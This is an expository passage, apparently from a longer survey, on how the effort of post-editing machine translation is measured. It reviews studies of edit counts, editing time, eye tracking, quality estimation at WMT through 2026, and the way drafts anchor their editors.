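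In *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, Nunes Vieira (2017) checked three methods of measuring mental effort against one another. Nineteen people post-edited English drafts of French news articles while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements, and rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 after each sentence. Nine other people edited the same texts while thinking aloud. Nunes Vieira used the first group's eye movements and ratings to sort 41 sentences into three levels of effort, then counted the steps in the second group's transcripts.

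| Average | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a fixation (seconds) | 0.243 | 0.262 | 0.293 |
| Fixations per source character | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| Effort rating | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Think-aloud steps per source word | 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

The first three rows had to rise because they were used to define the levels. The last row is a better test because it comes from different people using a different method. The number of steps still nearly tripled from the easiest sentences to the hardest, so a good part of the effort depends on the sentence and its draft, whoever does the editing.

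Only the transcripts show what the editors spent their effort on. Grammar and vocabulary each took up more than a quarter of the steps, and both increased with the level of effort. Steps that drew on knowledge of the text's readers and real-world use were instead most frequent at the low level of effort, where most of them concerned a single sentence. In it, the French article gave a website's address and added in brackets that the site was in English for now, with a French translation to follow. Most of the editors deleted this note because it was no use to English readers. The machine had translated it acceptably, but deleting it would add eleven deletions to the draft's edit count.

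Each method has drawbacks. To get clean eye-tracking data, Nunes Vieira showed the eye-tracking group one sentence at a time, and he barred both groups from looking anything up. Krings's experiments had already shown that thinking aloud slows people down. Ratings are easy to collect, but they record impressions, which can be wrong. For example, some of Autodesk's translators believed that they lost speed on longer sentences, but the timings contradicted this.

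### When a draft looks worse than its edit count

In *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, Koponen (2012) looked for sentences where people's impressions of how much editing was needed disagreed with the edit count. She used English news that a statistical system had translated into Spanish. Three professional translators had rated how much editing each draft needed, from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 5 (little or none), and an editor had corrected it.

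Koponen picked 37 drafts that raters had expected to need changes to at least half the text, but that ended up with an edit rate of 33 percent or less. She compared them with 37 drafts that had similar edit rates and good ratings. The poorly rated drafts were about twice as long, with an average of 40 words and punctuation marks against 19. Editors had also moved more of the words in them, 24 percent compared with 15 percent in the well-rated drafts. The share of words that editors had changed in other ways was almost the same in both groups.

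An edit rate divides the number of edits by the number of words, so it doesn't show the extra effort a longer sentence can take. Eight edits in 40 words and four edits in 20 words give the same rate, but the first editor has to find twice as many faults in twice as much text. Koponen suggests that length itself also makes it harder to see what needs changing, and that long sentences might be easier to judge and edit in shorter pieces.

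She also examined 35 drafts with the opposite mismatch, where raters expected few changes but editors made many. These drafts more often had the right word in the wrong form, such as an adjective with the wrong ending, while poorly rated drafts that needed as much editing had more words that editors replaced outright. Fixing an ending evidently takes an editor little effort, although it counts as one edit like any other.

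Koponen treats the gap between rating and edit count as a sign of mental effort, but under-correction could produce the same gap. If the raters notice ten errors and the editor fixes only six, the draft gets a poor rating and a low edit count. Koponen came across some corrected versions that left out words or entire clauses from the source, and one where the editor had added a conversion from miles to kilometres per hour. These were isolated cases, and she did not examine them in detail or check systematically whether the corrections were right.

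### The time each kind of error takes

Editing time should reflect some of the thinking that an edit count leaves out. Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* by comparing sentences that were slow to edit with sentences that were quick. According to the summary in *Measuring Post-editing Time and Effort for Different Types of Machine Translation Errors* (Zaretskaya, Vela and colleagues, 2016), the quick sentences contained more wrong word forms and synonym substitutions, and the slow ones contained more mistranslated idioms, untranslated words and words in the wrong order.

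Most sentences contain several errors, so it is hard to tell which one took the time to correct. Zaretskaya and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 200 English sentences whose German drafts had exactly one error each, according to professional annotators. The drafts came from statistical, rule-based and hybrid systems. Nineteen translation students corrected them in an online editing program, with four or five students on most sentences. Braces marked the error, so the students only had to fix it. The program also gave each correction an edit score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of words changed.

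| Kind of error | Sentences | Average time (seconds) | Average edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly literal phrase | 18 | 57.6 | 0.43 |
| Name of a company, product or the like | 6 | 55.6 | 0.30 |
| Other mistranslation | 41 | 46.8 | 0.26 |
| Spelling | 9 | 39.9 | 0.16 |
| Function word, such as an article | 30 | 37.2 | 0.18 |
| Word order | 9 | 37.0 | 0.16 |
| Local convention | 14 | 35.3 | 0.22 |
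| Omission | 12 | 33.0 | 0.17 |
| Word form | 34 | 32.8 | 0.18 |
| Typography | 7 | 27.1 | 0.36 |

Errors of meaning took the longest to fix. Typographical errors were the quickest to fix but had the second-highest edit score. Word order errors took less time than might be expected, given that Koponen's raters had marked sentences down for them. Zaretskaya and colleagues suggest that editors think such errors are harder to fix than they are. The sentences may also have made the task easier, because they averaged about ten words and braces already marked the error. In a long sentence, much of the difficulty is working out which words are misplaced.

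Across all the corrections, time and edit score had a correlation of only 0.10. That figure probably understates the connection. The program measured time for the whole sentence but edits as a share of its words, so changing one word scores higher in a short sentence even if the work is identical. The drafts were also much alike, with one error each, which left little variation to correlate. Lacruz and colleagues' drafts ranged from near-perfect sentences to gibberish, and in their study the edit rate and the pauses rose together. So all the measures can usually separate a good draft from a terrible one, but they disagree when the drafts are of similar quality, which makes them less useful for choosing between two good systems.

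### The Ghent experiment

In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) at Ghent University compared most of these measures. They recorded 13 professional translators and 10 master's students, all native Dutch speakers. All but one of the professionals had 5 to 18 years of full-time experience. The texts were eight extracts of about 150 words each from English newspaper articles. Google Translate, then a statistical system, had produced Dutch drafts of them in January 2014. Each person post-edited four of the texts and translated the other four from scratch. Participants were told to produce work of publishable quality and had no time limit. Software logged their keystrokes and an eye tracker recorded their eye movements.

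Two of the researchers had already marked the errors in the drafts. They first read the Dutch alone for language errors, then compared it with the English for errors of meaning. They weighted each error from 0 to 4 by seriousness. In one draft, "donned shades" ("put on sunglasses") became the Dutch for "created shadows". The researchers classed the noun as a wrong word sense, since a shade can be a shadow, and the verb as a "meaning shift", a label for mistranslations that fit no other category.

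This gave 721 edited sentences. The team analysed them with statistical models that allow for some people being slow and some sentences being hard, regardless of the draft's quality. The analysis included seven measures: HTER, time per word, the number of fixations, their average length, the pause ratio, the average pause ratio, and the number of production units, which are bursts of typing separated by pauses of at least a second.

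Worse drafts took longer to edit and led to more fixations, more bursts of typing, a higher HTER and a lower average pause ratio. Draft quality had no significant effect on average fixation length or on the pause ratio, which depended instead on who was editing. Students spent 85 percent of their editing time in pauses, and professionals spent 78 percent.

The team then asked which kinds of error best accounted for each measure.

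| Measure | Kinds of error that the analysis kept |
|---|---|
| HTER | Agreement, spelling, meaning shifts |
| Bursts of typing | Grammar, structure, word order, meaning shifts |
| Pause ratio | Grammar |
| Average pause ratio | Structure, coherence |
| Time per word | Coherence |
| Fixations per word | Coherence, meaning shifts |
| Average length of a fixation | Meaning shifts |

Spelling errors and agreement errors, such as an adjective that doesn't match its noun, mattered only for HTER. Coherence errors, where the text doesn't hang together logically, had the greatest effect on time but were dropped from the analysis of HTER. Improving a system's agreement could therefore lower its HTER without saving users much time.

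The details are less certain than this contrast. The researchers tested more than a dozen kinds of error against seven measures, and with that many combinations some links will appear by chance. When they tested each kind of error separately, those linked to bursts of typing and to the two pause ratios no longer had a significant effect. The links between coherence errors and time, and between agreement errors and HTER, held up. The researchers also left out texts whose drafts were unusually good or bad, so the results apply to drafts of middling quality.

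Experience made less difference than the team expected. Students averaged 4.75 seconds a word and an HTER of 52 percent, while professionals averaged 4.56 seconds and 53 percent. Both HTERs are more than double the average for newswire in GALE. The two studies used different languages and systems, and they also gave different instructions. GALE's editors had to keep their changes to a minimum, while the Ghent translators were preparing text for publication, so some of their edits were probably optional.

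The averages also show that a count of fixations is close to a measure of time. The professionals made 18.3 fixations per word, averaging 0.241 seconds each, which accounts for 4.4 of the 4.56 seconds they spent per word. Someone working at a screen is almost always looking at something. Moorkens likewise found that the count correlated very strongly with editing time. The average length of a fixation does provide separate information, but in Ghent it barely changed with the quality of the draft.

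### The editor's share of the score

Editors differ more in their time and keystrokes than in the number of changes they make. Koponen's survey credits this finding to Tatsumi and Roturier (2010) and to the 2012 study of editing time. Daems and colleagues say that keystrokes in the 2012 study were unrelated to the kind of error and depended more on the editor, so they counted bursts of typing instead.

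Zaretskaya and colleagues had all nineteen of their students correct the same ten sentences, then calculated how well the students agreed. They used a scale on which 1 means that all the variation comes from the sentences and 0 means that none does. Agreement was higher for edits (0.36) than for time (0.16). Even with the error in braces, most of the variation in both measures came from the student or from chance.

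Averaging over several editors makes a score steadier. If agreement between single editors is r, the reliability of an average over k editors is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To reach 0.8, a common standard for a dependable measurement, we would need about 7 editors per sentence when measuring edits and about 21 when measuring time. Ten sentences are too few to take these numbers literally, and trained professionals might agree better than students. Still, if only one person is timed on each draft, differences in editing time largely reflect how fast each person works.

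One remedy is to compare each person's editing speed with their own speed when working from scratch. Autodesk's translators ranged from 400 to 1,800 words an hour, so their raw speeds would have been useless for judging the drafts. But each had also translated from scratch, and measuring the gain over that baseline removes much of the difference between fast and slow translators. Editing time compared with such a baseline is the right measure of what a draft saves, and a count of edits can't replace it.

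Edit counts can rank two systems on the same texts with fewer editors and no special equipment, but they reward a system for avoiding errors that are easy to fix. Pauses, eye fixations and spoken thoughts can help a developer learn why a certain kind of sentence gives editors trouble, but the studies that used them involved between one and a few dozen people, under conditions unfamiliar to most professionals. Ratings are the best guide to whether editors will find the work tolerable, but they are a poor basis for setting editors' pay.

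None of these measures detects an error that the editor missed. An eye tracker can record that someone looked straight at a wrong figure and moved on, but the log will show a sentence that took little time or effort. Somebody else has to check the finished text to find the error, as Autodesk's reviewers did.

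## 2011 to 2026: better translation systems and the retreat from edit counts

A translation company wants to know how much work a draft needs before it pays anyone to correct it. Quality estimation tries to answer this with a program that predicts how good a draft is from the source sentence and the draft, without a reference translation. Researchers train and test the program on thousands of drafts that already have scores, and it learns to reproduce whatever those scores measure. At first, the scores mostly measured correction effort. By 2026, researchers had largely replaced those scores with people's direct judgments of the translation.

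### Predicting the editor's work

Much of this research takes place in the shared tasks of the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where the organisers give every team the same data and compare the teams' predictions with withheld scores. In the first quality estimation task, in 2012, teams predicted how much editing translators thought a draft would need, on a scale from 1 to 5 like the one in Koponen's study. In 2013, they predicted HTER and, in a separate task, editing time. HTER became the usual target, and it was convenient because any corrected draft provides a score.

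HTER's reputation rested largely on the 2006 experiment with Arabic news, which Graham and colleagues considered too small to justify that reputation. The experiment covered only one language pair, and the wide gap in quality between its two systems could have exaggerated HTER's agreement with human ratings. Coaching the editors to keep their edit counts low also gave HTER an unfair advantage over other metrics such as HBLEU, which is BLEU calculated against the corrected draft.

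In 2016, Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine language pairs, with drafts from the 131 systems in WMT's 2013 translation task. A volunteer corrected each draft without coaching, but was still told to make as few changes as possible. Crowd workers then rated on a 100-point scale how strongly they agreed that the draft "adequately expresses the meaning" of a reference translation.

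This rating method is called direct assessment. To screen out careless workers, the researchers hid damaged copies of some drafts among the real ones and discarded the ratings of anyone who couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They adjusted the remaining ratings for each worker's leniency, then took the average of at least 15 ratings for each draft.

HTER's correlation with these averages ranged from 0.543 for English to German to 0.779 for German to English, and was below 0.6 for three of the nine pairs. HTER therefore accounted for between 29 and 61 percent of the variation in the ratings (the squares of the lowest and highest correlations). HBLEU did significantly better for two pairs and showed no significant difference for the other seven, so HTER's particular way of counting edits gave it no advantage. Using a corrected draft as the reference mattered much more. Against ordinary references,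 TER's correlations were only 0.041 to 0.508, and they were lower than HTER's for every pair.

Graham and colleagues then re-ranked the 17 quality estimation systems in WMT's 2013 HTER task by how well they predicted direct assessment. The fifth-place system moved up to first, and the second-place system fell to seventh. The researchers concluded that HTER was not an adequate substitute for human assessment and recommended direct assessment instead.

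The two rankings are closer than those examples suggest. Across all 17 systems, the ranks correlate at 0.91, and the same seven systems fill the top seven places in both. Within those seven, however, the correlation is −0.07, so HTER could separate the strong systems from the weak ones but was no help in choosing among the strong ones.

Some drafts had an HTER of zero and a poor rating. Two of them averaged 43 out of 100. In one, the system translated "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought" as an ungrammatical Spanish sentence about being more "from Mexico", and the editor left it unchanged. In the other, it translated "A straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo*, "a simple man". This is acceptable, but the raters wrongly marked it down because the reference used *sincero*, "sincere".

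### From ratings to marked errors

WMT introduced direct assessment into its quality estimation tasks in 2020, according to *PreQuEL* (2022). WMT's *Results on the Quality Estimation Shared Task* lists direct assessment as a target for seven language pairs that year and post-editing effort for two.

When most drafts are good, untrained crowd raters may not notice the small differences between them. *Remedy* (2025), a paper on automatic evaluation, gives this as the reason for trusting Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) more than crowd ratings for high-quality translations. In MQM, professional translators mark each error in the draft and label its type and severity. The score is the sum of the penalties. At WMT, the penalty is generally 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated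 Translation Evaluation Systems*.

In the invented pump manual, the draft would be penalised 1 point for "Realise" and 5 for the wrong pressure, whereas HTER counts them equally. The weights are a convention, though. An annotator who overlooks the wrong pressure will also give the draft too good a score, just as an editor would.

The change was gradual. By 2023, teams had to find the faulty stretches of text as well as predict quality for sentences and words (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, 2023). The survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) still lists HTER as a target for sentence-level prediction, along with direct assessment and MQM.

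In 2025, WMT merged its quality estimation task with its task for scoring translations against a reference. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the merged task with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano*, which means "We don't speak Italian", and the draft translation "I don't speak Spanish!" One program has to predict a low score, such as 25 percent, another has to mark the wrong words, and a third has to correct them.

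The human scores for 14 of the 16 language pairs came from error span annotation, a simpler method related to MQM. Annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100. The scores for the other two pairs came from MQM.

Edit counts were still used only in the correction task, where the organisers wanted improvements with as few changes as possible. The counts now measured how much a program changed a draft. The programs could improve the drafts but had difficulty keeping their changes to a minimum.

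In the scoring task, large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems. For individual segments, which can be several sentences long, older measures that compare the draft with a reference translation did better. A company deciding which drafts to send to an editor needs segment scores, and it has no reference translation to compare the drafts with.

WMT (2026) again used human error annotation as the standard for its 2026 tasks. It converts marked errors into a score out of 100 by subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A major error therefore counts as much as four minor ones, down from five in WMT's earlier MQM scores.

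Post-editing was still in use in 2026, when some of the reference translations were machine drafts that people had corrected. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, also lists a paper on LocQE, which uses post-edits to adapt quality estimation to a company's own material.

### Time saved per point of quality

A company choosing between two systems also wants to know how much time the better one will save. In 2016, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn measured this in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, using nine English–Spanish statistical systems. They trained the best one on 14.7 million sentences and halved the amount for each successive system, down to 57,000. The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 30.4 down to 24.9.

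Nine professional translators corrected machine translations of the same four news texts, each about 650 words long, to the standard of a human translation. Each translator worked on drafts from all nine systems but never saw the same source sentence twice.

Each additional BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds a word, or 3 to 4 percent of the editing time. Editors took 5.03 seconds a word with the worst system and 4.06 with the best, and HTER fell from 50.3 to 40.8 percent. The number of insertions and deletions in the editing log was not significantly related to system quality. The log includes changes that editors later undid, so it also reflects how each person works.

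In the paper, average HTER and average time correlate at 0.87 across the nine systems but at only 0.21 across the nine translators. The slowest translator spent 6.36 seconds a word and the fastest 2.86, but their HTERs were similar, at 39 and 37 percent. The slowest left the editing program more than 100 times per text, probably to look things up. Edits can therefore be a fair guide to time when the same people correct every system's drafts, but they are a poor guide to how long any one person takes.

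Sanchez-Torron and Koehn also marked the errors that remained after editing, using a version of MQM, and set a pass mark for each sentence. With the worst system, 32 of 135 edited sentences failed, compared with 15 of 132 for the best. They concluded that worse drafts lead to worse finished translations. If so, editing time understates the harm a bad system does, because editors spend longer and still leave more errors.

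Their evidence for this is thin, however. The system ranked sixth by BLEU had the fewest failures, 10 of 134, and no two systems differed significantly except that one and the worst.

### Neural systems

Over the next few years, most translation companies moved from statistical systems to neural ones, which generate a translation with a neural network instead of assembling it from stored phrases. Neural drafts are usually more fluent.

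*How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019) tested drafts that Google's neural system produced in May 2017. Thirty master's students in China produced Chinese versions of two English technical texts (a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual) and two English promotional brochures (for Coca-Cola and Starbucks). Half the students translated each text from scratch while the other half edited the machine's version.

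Editing saved more than 3 seconds a word on the technical texts. It was also faster on average for the brochures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Time spent in pauses fell significantly for both, by 2.24 seconds a word for the technical texts and 1.27 for the brochures. Jia and colleagues interpreted this as a saving in mental effort, even without a clear saving in time. Krings had found the opposite with systems from around 1990. The contrast between time and pauses is weaker than it looks, because total time includes pauses. If typing time varies a lot between students, a saving can be clear in the pauses but not in the total.

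The four judges scored the brochure drafts higher than the technical drafts, yet the students took longer to edit the brochures. The students reported spending more effort on the brochures' style, and many of those changes were probably optional. The judges' agreement was barely better than chance, however, so the comparison of draft quality is not very reliable.

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues studied the choice companies now face, mostly between good systems. Fifteen professionals worked on 99 English segments from news, legal, audit and technical documents, averaging 25 words each. The Czech drafts came from 13 neural systems and an existing human translation, and the researchers didn't tell the editors which drafts were human. Some documents had no draft. The researchers measured the size of the changes with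 a similarity score based on shared strings of letters, where 1 means the editor changed nothing.

| Draft | BLEU | Similarity to edited version | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (translation from scratch) | – | – | 6.00 |
| System with the lowest BLEU | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.13 |
| Fastest system to edit | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.10 |
| Google | 37.6 | 0.80 | 4.52 |
| System that translates whole documents | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.01 |
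| Human translation | – | 0.90 | 3.17 |

Editors made fewer changes to drafts from better systems. They replaced about 9.7 words per segment in the weakest system's drafts and 5.3 in Google's, a drop of 45 percent, but time per word fell by only 12 percent. Across all 13 systems, editing time had no clear relation to quality. Each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.044 more seconds per word overall, but 0.514 fewer seconds among the best eight systems. Zouhar and colleagues warn against reading either slope literally. Editing took an average of 5.83 seconds per word, barely less than translating from scratch, and for six of the systems it took longer.

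The experiment was a weak test of whether quality affects editing time, though. Only one person edited each system's draft of a given document, and there were eight documents, so each system's average depends on the speed of eight people at most. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's translators differed by a factor of two, far more than their systems did. A few slow editors could explain the 8.01 seconds for the system that translates whole documents, whose drafts needed as little change as Google's. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers handled breaks. They capped the time before the first edit at 10 seconds a word, because the raw log contained pauses of up to 1,482 seconds a word. Quality may therefore still affect time, but any effect was too small to stand out from the differences between editors.

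### Six target languages

In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) found a closer match between edits and time. They hired 18 professional translators, three for each of six target languages, to work on the same 112 short English documents. For each document, one translator per language translated from scratch, another edited a Google Translate draft, and the third edited a draft from mBART-50, a weaker system that anyone can download.

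| Target language | Words per minute from scratch | Words per minute with Google | Gain with Google | Gain with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 32% | 23% |

All the figures are medians, so the gains can't be calculated exactly from the speeds. In every language, Google's drafts needed fewer edits than mBART-50's and were faster to correct. Translators left about a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only about 3 percent of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. Sarti and colleagues conclude that the number of edits and the editing time were generally consistent.

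This is compatible with the Czech results, because the two systems differed in quality much more than most of the Czech systems did. For Arabic, Google's BLEU score was 34.1 and mBART-50's was 17.0. A large improvement in quality saves a measurable amount of time, but a small improvement to an already good system may not.

BLEU scores did not predict which languages would gain the most speed. Google's highest score was for Vietnamese (45.1), which had the smallest gain, and its lowest was for Dutch (29.1), which had the largest. BLEU scores are not really comparable between languages, so a buyer should not expect them to predict this. The translators' impressions were not fully reliable either, since four of the 18 thought that post-editing had slowed them down, although all of them were faster with the drafts.

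Sarti and colleagues did not check the quality of the edited texts, so some of the speed could have come from less careful work. Each language had three translators, so differences between languages are also partly differences between translators.

### The cost of reading

Edits can fall much faster than time because an editor has to check a good draft too. A simple model divides the time into two parts:

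seconds per word = checking time + share of words changed × seconds per change

Suppose that checking takes 3 seconds a word and each change takes another 10. If the editor changes 30 percent of the words, the total is 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 seconds a word. A system that halves the changes reduces the total to 4.5 seconds, so a 50 percent cut in edits saves 25 percent of the time. With a perfect system, the editor would still spend 3 seconds a word on checking.

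The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In a study by Zaretskaya and colleagues, students took longer to fix errors of meaning than wrong word endings, and a fluent neural system gets most of the endings right. If the average change now takes 20 seconds, editing with half as many changes takes 3 + 0.15 × 20 = 6 seconds a word, and the better system saves no time.

The best evidence that checking takes a lot of time comes from the human translation in the Czech experiment. Professionals needed 3.17 seconds a word to edit it, more than half the time it took to translate from scratch. Seventeen other professionals then reviewed the edited texts. They made few changes (the versions before and after review had an average similarity of 0.93) but still averaged 3.42 seconds a word. Both times include some editing as well as reading.

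Checking time also depends on the person, the text and how thorough the person means to be. The reviewers spent 5.31 seconds a word on the human translation when nobody had edited it first, while the first group of editors had spent 3.17 on the same text. In *DivEMT*, the Dutch translators edited Google's drafts at a median of about 2.1 seconds a word, including all their changes, so their checking must have taken less than that.

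The Turkish results fit the model. Google's Turkish drafts needed relatively few edits but increased translators' speed by only 34 percent. The Turkish translators were the fastest from scratch, at about 3.4 seconds a word, so a couple of seconds of checking per word would use up most of the time a draft could save them. This would also help explain why ALPAC's and Autodesk's fastest translators gained least from drafts. It can't explain why some Czech systems' drafts took longer to correct than translating from scratch, unless checking and repairing a draft can take more work than writing a new sentence. The timing data for individual systems are too noisy to settle that.

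### Drafts that need no editor

A better system can reduce the number of changes, but checking still takes time as long as somebody has to read every sentence. The only way to save that time is to know which sentences nobody needs to read. In 2026, WMT added a task in which a program labels each segment as error-free or not, to find segments that people can publish or use "without further human intervention".

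A program that identified every sentence an editor would leave unchanged would save more work in some languages than in others. In *DivEMT*, it would have let the Dutch and Italian translators skip about a quarter of Google's sentences, but the Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators almost none.

WMT scores the programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A program that puts the more common label on every segment scores 0. The coefficient treats the two kinds of mistake alike, although sending a sound segment to an editor only wastes a few seconds a word, while a faulty segment labeled "error-free" reaches the reader unchecked. The two labels also don't distinguish a clumsy verb from a wrong pressure limit, so a company using such a program would have to set its own, stricter threshold for text in which a mistake could hurt someone.

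## 2013 to 2026: how a draft biases its editor

Even when editors read every sentence of a draft, the draft affects which wordings come to mind and which faults they notice. Researchers have measured three effects, and each changes an edit count in a different way.

An editor tends to stay closer to a draft than he or she would have come working alone, an effect called anchoring. The draft of the invented pump manual reads, "Do not exceed 60 bar. Realise the test weekly." A translator working without it might have written, "Maximum pressure: 16 bar. Test the pump every week." An editor with the draft on the screen is more likely to write, "Do not exceed 16 bar. Run the test weekly." Leaving the incorrect 60 in place would be under-correction. Changing "weekly" to "every week" would be an optional edit, which is a change the editor prefers but the task does not require.

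Under-correction lowers the edit count, and optional edits raise it. Anchoring on acceptable wording doesn't distort the score, since HTER is meant to measure the distance to the nearest acceptable version. But anchoring may also cause under-correction, because an editor who has grown used to the draft's wording may stop checking it against the source.

Comparing the draft with the finished text can't separate these effects. An editor may leave a phrase alone because it is good or because they missed a mistake, and may change one to fix an error or to suit their own taste. To tell which, somebody has to judge the finished text against the source or compare it with the work of people who never saw the draft.

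### Translators with and without a draft

Green, Heer and Manning made the second kind of comparison in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013). They hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, and gave them 27 English sentences from four Wikipedia articles. Two articles were easy (the 1896 Olympics and the flag of Japan) and two were hard (schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem).

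Each translator translated some sentences from scratch and edited Google Translate's March 2012 drafts of the others. The researchers assigned sentences to the conditions at random and varied which condition came first, a precaution Autodesk's test lacked. Translators could edit the draft, ignore it or delete it. If they stopped typing for three minutes, the program submitted whatever they had written.

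To measure quality, crowd workers compared the 16 translations of each sentence two at a time, with three workers judging each of the 120 pairs. The workers also saw the English sentence and a human reference translation. A program then combined their choices into a ranking.

Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in all three languages. The edited translations also ranked higher in all three, though the evidence was weaker for German. With a draft, the translators typed less and paused less often, but their pauses were longer and took up more of their time.

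To test for anchoring, Green and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn Google's draft into each finished translation, including translations by people who had never seen the draft. In every language, the edited translations were significantly closer to the draft than the unaided ones were, though they usually differed from both.

So the drafts anchored the translators and, on average, improved their work. A draft can supply a term or phrase that the translator would not have thought of. But the crowd workers judged single sentences, so they could not have noticed a fault that only shows across a paragraph, such as a term that changes halfway through.

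The translators didn't know where the drafts came from. One praised them as far better than Google's, and added that starting from scratch was usually quicker than working from Google's drafts.

### Mistakes that an editor accepted

Anchoring does harm when the editor keeps wrong wording. Picinini and Ueffing counted such cases at eBay in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* (2017). They took 713 segments (14,986 words) of English product descriptions that Microsoft's statistical system had translated into Portuguese and one editor had corrected. A second editor then prepared a version as close to perfect as possible. Picinini and Ueffing compared the three texts and counted a "bias error" wherever the first editor had accepted a mistake from the draft.

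They found 270, or 18 per 1,000 words. Their own rule of thumb for a high-quality translation was no more than 2 errors of any kind per 1,000.

Many of the mistakes involved a word with two meanings. For a publisher of "materials of benefit to the bar", the draft translated "bar" as a place that serves drinks instead of the legal profession. It translated "conscious" in "performance-conscious photographer" as awake. "Neck pain" also became throat pain, and "parent and child" became father and son. The draft also mishandled modifiers that apply to several nouns, so that in a list of veteran DJs, public speakers and musicians, only the musicians were veterans. Most of these sentences presumably read well enough in Portuguese, and comparing them with the English would have exposed the errors.

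The edit counts pointed the wrong way. Picinini and Ueffing used the word error rate, which is like TER without the moves.

| Average word error rate | Segments with no bias errors | Segments with bias errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the draft to the first editor's version | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| From the first editor's version to the second editor's | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The first editor made fewer edits in the segments where they left mistakes, so the drafts of those segments looked better when judged by the number of edits. The second editor then had to make more than twice as many changes to those segments.

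This does not prove that the draft caused the mistakes. All 270 errors came from one editor, nobody translated the same descriptions from scratch, and a hurried or poorly informed translator could also have misread "bar". To find and exclude places where the editor had skipped the work, Picinini and Ueffing plotted the average edit rate over the previous 30 segments. The line dipped twice, and one of the dips turned out to be a stretch that the editor had not properly edited. But a chart can't show whether an editor considered a particular phrase and accepted it or never really read it.

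### Half the errors

In *Source or Target First?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues asked 20 master's students in Geneva to edit a machine translation until it was good enough to publish. The neural system DeepL had translated the text, an English news article of about 540 words, in February 2020. Twelve students edited the French draft and eight the Italian. A professor for each language had listed in advance the errors that a student ought to correct, 52 in the French draft and 42 in the Italian.

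The researchers tested whether students would be less anchored if they read the source first. For half of the article, the program showed the English sentence, and the student had to click a button to see the draft. For the other half, it showed the draft and hid the English.

| | English first | Draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per word | 6.60 | 6.42 |
| Share of marked errors corrected | 50.5% | 50.0% |
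| Optional edits per 100 words | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Only the difference in optional edits was statistically significant. Seeing the English first apparently made the students a little more willing to depart from the draft, but no better at finding its mistakes.

The students also used the two displays differently. When the English came first, they looked at it for an average of 4.2 seconds before opening the draft, about normal reading time. When the draft came first, they spent an average of 57.8 seconds on it before opening the English. Screen recordings showed that most had begun to edit or look things up by then, and some had edited the entire sentence. An editor who works that way can fix clumsy wording but is unlikely to notice a factual error, such as a wrong pressure.

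The low share of corrections depends partly on how strict the professors were. Only one professor marked the errors in each language, using a scheme for grading human translations, so the lists may include errors that another professor would not have marked.

Volkart and colleagues' averages also show how an edit count can be right by accident. A student who corrected half of the 52 French errors would make 26 repairs and, at the average rate, about 25 optional edits, for a total of about 51. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the draft had needed about 51 corrections. That is almost exactly the professor's figure, but half of the errors would still be in the text.

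### Traces in the finished text

If editors stay close to drafts, edited translations should have something in common that ordinary translations lack. Researchers call these traces "post-editese". Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three existing collections of translations, covering five language directions and drafts from rule-based, statistical and neural systems. Two of his measures describe vocabulary:

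Lexical variety = number of different words ÷ total number of words

Lexical density = number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs ÷ total number of words

In all six comparisons, lexical variety was 1 to 5 percent lower in the edited texts than in the human translations. It was lower still in the raw machine output, by 3 to 11 percent. Systems tend to choose the most common translation of a word, and editors restore only some of the variety. Lexical density was also lower in the edited texts, by up to 4 percent.

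Toral's other two measures compare the translation with its source. Nouns, verbs and other parts of speech appeared in an order more typical of the source language in the edited texts than in the human translations. The edited texts' sentence lengths were also closer to the source in five of the six comparisons, although one of those five differences was not statistically significant.

Two of the three collections have flaws that could produce or hide such differences. In one, professionals did the post-editing but the human translators were volunteers. In the other, the source texts were translations from Czech, and the human translators had worked from the Czech. The third collection, Chinese news translated into English, has neither problem. Its post-edited texts had 4.8 percent less lexical variety than the human translations but only 0.5 percent lower lexical density.

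Toral cites a study that looked for post-editese and didn't find it. Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017) asked translation students to pick out the edited texts among English news articles translated into Dutch. Neither the students nor a program that used 55 linguistic features could do it. This is compatible with Toral's result, because an average difference of a few percent over hundreds of sentences may be far too small to show whether any one text was edited.

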